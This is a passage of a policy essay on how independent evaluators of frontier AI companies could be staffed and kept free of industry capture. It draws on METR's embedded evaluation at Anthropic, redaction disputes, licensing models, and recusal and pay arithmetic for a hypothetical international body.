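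Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a federal agency instead. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) describes it as an FAA for AI that could block model releases from its first day. The government would employ, pay and dismiss the experts, so companies would not control the budget. But the Boeing case shows that an agency with full legal powers can still hand most of the checking back to the company. Staff would also be exposed to an administration that disliked their former employer, as Collin Burns reportedly found.

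Both men want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach, so neither plan is international in the way that the IAEA is. Other countries might accept the body's findings, as many accept FAA certificates, but they would have no say over who worked there. China would be unlikely to let such a body inspect its developers.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei made a second proposal, that each frontier AI developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Anthropic began to carry out the proposal on its own.

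Anthropic started with METR, the non-profit evaluator. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR employs them and can dismiss them. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in categories that the two sides defined beforehand, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

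SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not really independent and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The last point is the most serious, because it undermines the comparison with banks. A bank cannot send its supervisor away, and the supervisor can impose penalties, whereas METR can only publish, and only while Anthropic gives it access. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legal right of access would answer much of this objection.

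Gyges's evidence on independence comes partly from METR itself, which has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Cultural capture develops in these conditions. Gyges points out that an accountant with a close personal tie to an audit client would usually have to stand aside.

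METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In May 2026 it reviewed the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff that was too small and too vague, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including the results of its own tests. A captured evaluator would probably have kept quiet about the survey, but one critical review cannot show whether friendship softened METR's other judgements.

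In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should have no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The equity rule would still let someone who owns shares in OpenAI evaluate Anthropic. After the Hopveus ruling, an EU body that allowed this would risk losing in court. Operational independence is also hard to achieve fully when evaluators use the company's offices and equipment.

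### What METR learned and could not publish

METR's biggest study of Anthropic so far shows how much an evaluator can do with deep access but without control over what it publishes. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI development. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

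Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They thought AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

METR needed inside access to reach these conclusions, and that access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private views. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

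METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The wording mattered because a doubling was close to a warning threshold in the company's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

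Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and describe in general terms what was missing, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore know that important evidence exists but have to trust METR's reading of it. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might well have read it differently.

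Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by arguing that the details could help other laboratories move faster, an argument the company later repeated to British MPs. He also called the details commercially sensitive. The concern about speed has merit, because if fast progress is dangerous, publishing a guide to it would be reckless. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which reason explains a particular deletion.

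The subject of a study also seems to affect how much companies disclose. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered an earlier pilot on a different risk, involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, with noted exceptions, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Questions about how a company makes progress come much closer to its trade secrets.

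Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. Partway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests, although Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions might affect its future access to companies. An international body would face the same pressure unless a treaty or national law guaranteed its access.

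Such an arrangement would be much stronger if someone other than the company settled disputes about redactions and recorded the reasons, and if a second team, bound by the same confidentiality, read the full evidence and stated publicly whether it agreed. Neither change would require publishing trade secrets. The IAEA also keeps much of what its inspectors see confidential, but it reaches its own conclusions and reports to a board of governments.

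The METR study also had a revolving-door problem. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. That was better than not disclosing it, but US patent examiners were most generous when they were in job talks with the company under review. An AI body could apply the European Medicines Agency's same-day rule from the start of serious talks, because much of the temptation has passed by the time someone decides to leave.

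### Private evaluators and licences

Companies could also choose their evaluators from a market. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to be licensed, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage on overriding state laws.

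Licensing gives the public a way to dismiss bad evaluators. If developers can hire any firm they like and no authority can disqualify it, evaluators have a reason to accommodate developers. Evaluators' employers would discipline careless staff but might be less willing to discipline staff who pleased the client.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a market in which governments would set the goals and license private regulators, and companies would have to buy the services of one of them. The regulators would employ the experts and pay them from developers' fees, and the government could remove a regulator by withdrawing its licence. The paper acknowledges that private regulators might help their customers to cheat, but argues that a government would have to watch only five or ten regulators instead of, for example,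 1,000 companies. That argument works for the many businesses that use AI, but not for frontier AI, where there might be as many regulators as developers.

Supporters of private governance also distrust government regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, universities, media companies and the healthcare industry, and that a central regulator might give in to them as easily as to AI companies. This concern is reasonable, and it applies more strongly to an international body, which would also face pressure from governments with AI industries to protect. But a private evaluator that depends on a few customers has a more direct reason to please them.

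### Keeping the industry out

Birhane and colleagues want a clearer separation between public and private interests, with binding rules on how governments deal with the AI industry. They draw on campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies. The international treaty on tobacco control requires governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's commercial interests. Under this model, public bodies would employ all the experts, pay them from public funds and exclude anyone working for a developer.

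The comparison with tobacco supports keeping companies away from decisions, but it is a weaker argument for excluding people with industry expertise. Scientists could show that smoking kills by studying smokers, without help from cigarette makers, whereas nobody outside an AI developer can study a model it has not released. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons why capture is more likely in industries such as AI: rapid innovation, companies that know much more than their regulators, and a concentration of resources in a few firms. Banning former employees would not reduce the companies' knowledge advantage and could increase it.

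The ban would have fewer drawbacks if more people learned about frontier models without working for a developer. Wei and colleagues recommend public computing infrastructure, research money from outside the industry and rules that give academics access to models. METR shows that people can develop this expertise outside the companies. It says it works with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. But it too relies on companies for access and free use of their models. Building a larger pool of such experts would also take years.

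### How many evaluators would recusal leave?

A hypothetical international body with 100 evaluators illustrates how different rules would limit staffing. Half of the evaluators have never worked for a frontier AI developer. The other half used to work for one of five companies: 20 for company A, 10 each for B and C, and five each for D and E. Of these 50 people, 20 left their company within the past two years and still hold its shares: eight from A, four each from B and C, and two each from D and E.

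| Rule | Left to assess A | Left to assess B or C | Left to assess D or E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former employees never assess their old company | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| The same, but only for two years after they leave | 92 | 96 | 98 |
| Former employees never assess their old company, and shareholders in any developer do no assessments | 68 | 74 | 77 |
| Nobody who left any developer in the past two years | 80 | 80 | 80 |
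| Nobody who has ever worked for any developer | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Simple recusal requires few extra staff. METR's study of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Repeating it at all five developers every three months would take about 11 people, so a body with only 50 evaluators could do this and still have time for other work.

The loss is greater among specialists. Suppose that only ten of the 100 evaluators understand how developers train their newest models, and that six came from A, two from B and two from universities. Recusal leaves four specialists to assess A, while a ban on anyone with a past tie to a developer leaves only the two from universities to assess every company. If one of those two falls ill, no one is left who can check the other's work. A body should therefore count how many evaluators have each skill before it chooses a rule, and recruit from several developers so that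 no single company has trained most of its experts in any subject.

Simple recusal has a different weakness because it lets people assess their former employer's competitors. Of the 80 people who could assess A, 30 used to work for its competitors, and for D the figure is 45 of 95. A company that received a bad result could object to such assessors, as the maker of Hopveus did. The risk is greatest with people who still hold shares in a competitor, since they could profit if the body delayed A's model.

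The body could require evaluators to sell their shares before they start, as Ian Hogarth did when he joined the British government. The 20 evaluators who recently left companies could then assess any company except their former employer. If they still seemed too close to the competition, they could run tests and explain the results but, like IARC's invited specialists, leave the final judgement to others. In the example, this would leave 68 people to decide on A, with up to 80 helping with the technical work, and 77 to decide on D or E, with up to 95 helping. That seems better than reducing every team to 50.

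Evaluators may be unable to sell their shares while a developer is private and restricts sales. An independent trustee could hold the shares, but this alone would not remove the conflict because evaluators would still know what they owned. Until they can sell, they could do work that involves no particular company, such as designing tests or training colleagues. If all 20 did this, the third row of the table would apply.

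A two-year limit on recusal would allow 12 of A's 20 former employees to work on A's files, though they might still have some loyalty to A. The body could let them join the team after two years but not lead it.

### Pay and the way out

Rules on entry help only if people apply. Britain's AI Security Institute pays staff below its senior leadership at most about $195,000. At that salary, the 100 evaluators would cost $19.5 million a year. Matching offers of $2 million from developers would cost $200 million, more than the IAEA's regular safeguards budget.

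A body that can't match such offers will lose people to the developers, but a ban on leaving for industry would cost them a lot of money. An evaluator who had to wait two years to take a job paying $2 million a year, and earned $195,000 a year elsewhere in the meantime, would give up about $3.6 million, or more than 18 years of her salary at the body. Many people with such prospects would refuse to join.

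A shorter ban on only some work would cost less. For two years, former evaluators could work for a new employer but not on its dealings with the body. The body could pay a salary during a full cooling-off period to the few who had seen a competitor's secrets. If 20 people left each year and all of them needed two years' pay, the body would be paying 40 people at any time, or $7.8 million a year. That would add 40% to the salary bill, so the body would have to reserve full bans for the most sensitive posts.

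Fixed-term contracts like the IAEA's need similar care because they keep staff looking for their next job. An AI body could offer permanent posts to some of its best evaluators, so that a few senior people would not have to consider what a developer might offer them.

### Who could remove an evaluator?

Governments could undo all these rules if they could refuse individual experts, as countries can refuse IAEA inspectors. In the invented example, suppose that A, B and C are American, D and E are Chinese, and former employees never assess their old company. If China refused everyone who had worked for an American developer, the team available for D would shrink from 95 to 55. If the United States refused everyone who had worked for a Chinese developer, the team for A would shrink from 80 to 70. Neither team would then include anyone who had worked for a developer in the other country, and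 each government could claim that its refusals protected the team's independence.

An oversight body could let a government or company object to an evaluator only on grounds listed in its rules, such as a recent job with a rival or undeclared shares. A panel of people from other countries could decide each objection within a few days and publish the result. The body's head would appoint and dismiss evaluators under those rules, and an evaluator could appeal to an independent tribunal, as UN staff already can. These rules would not stop a powerful government from refusing all access, but the government would have to do so openly instead of rejecting the most awkward evaluators one at a time.
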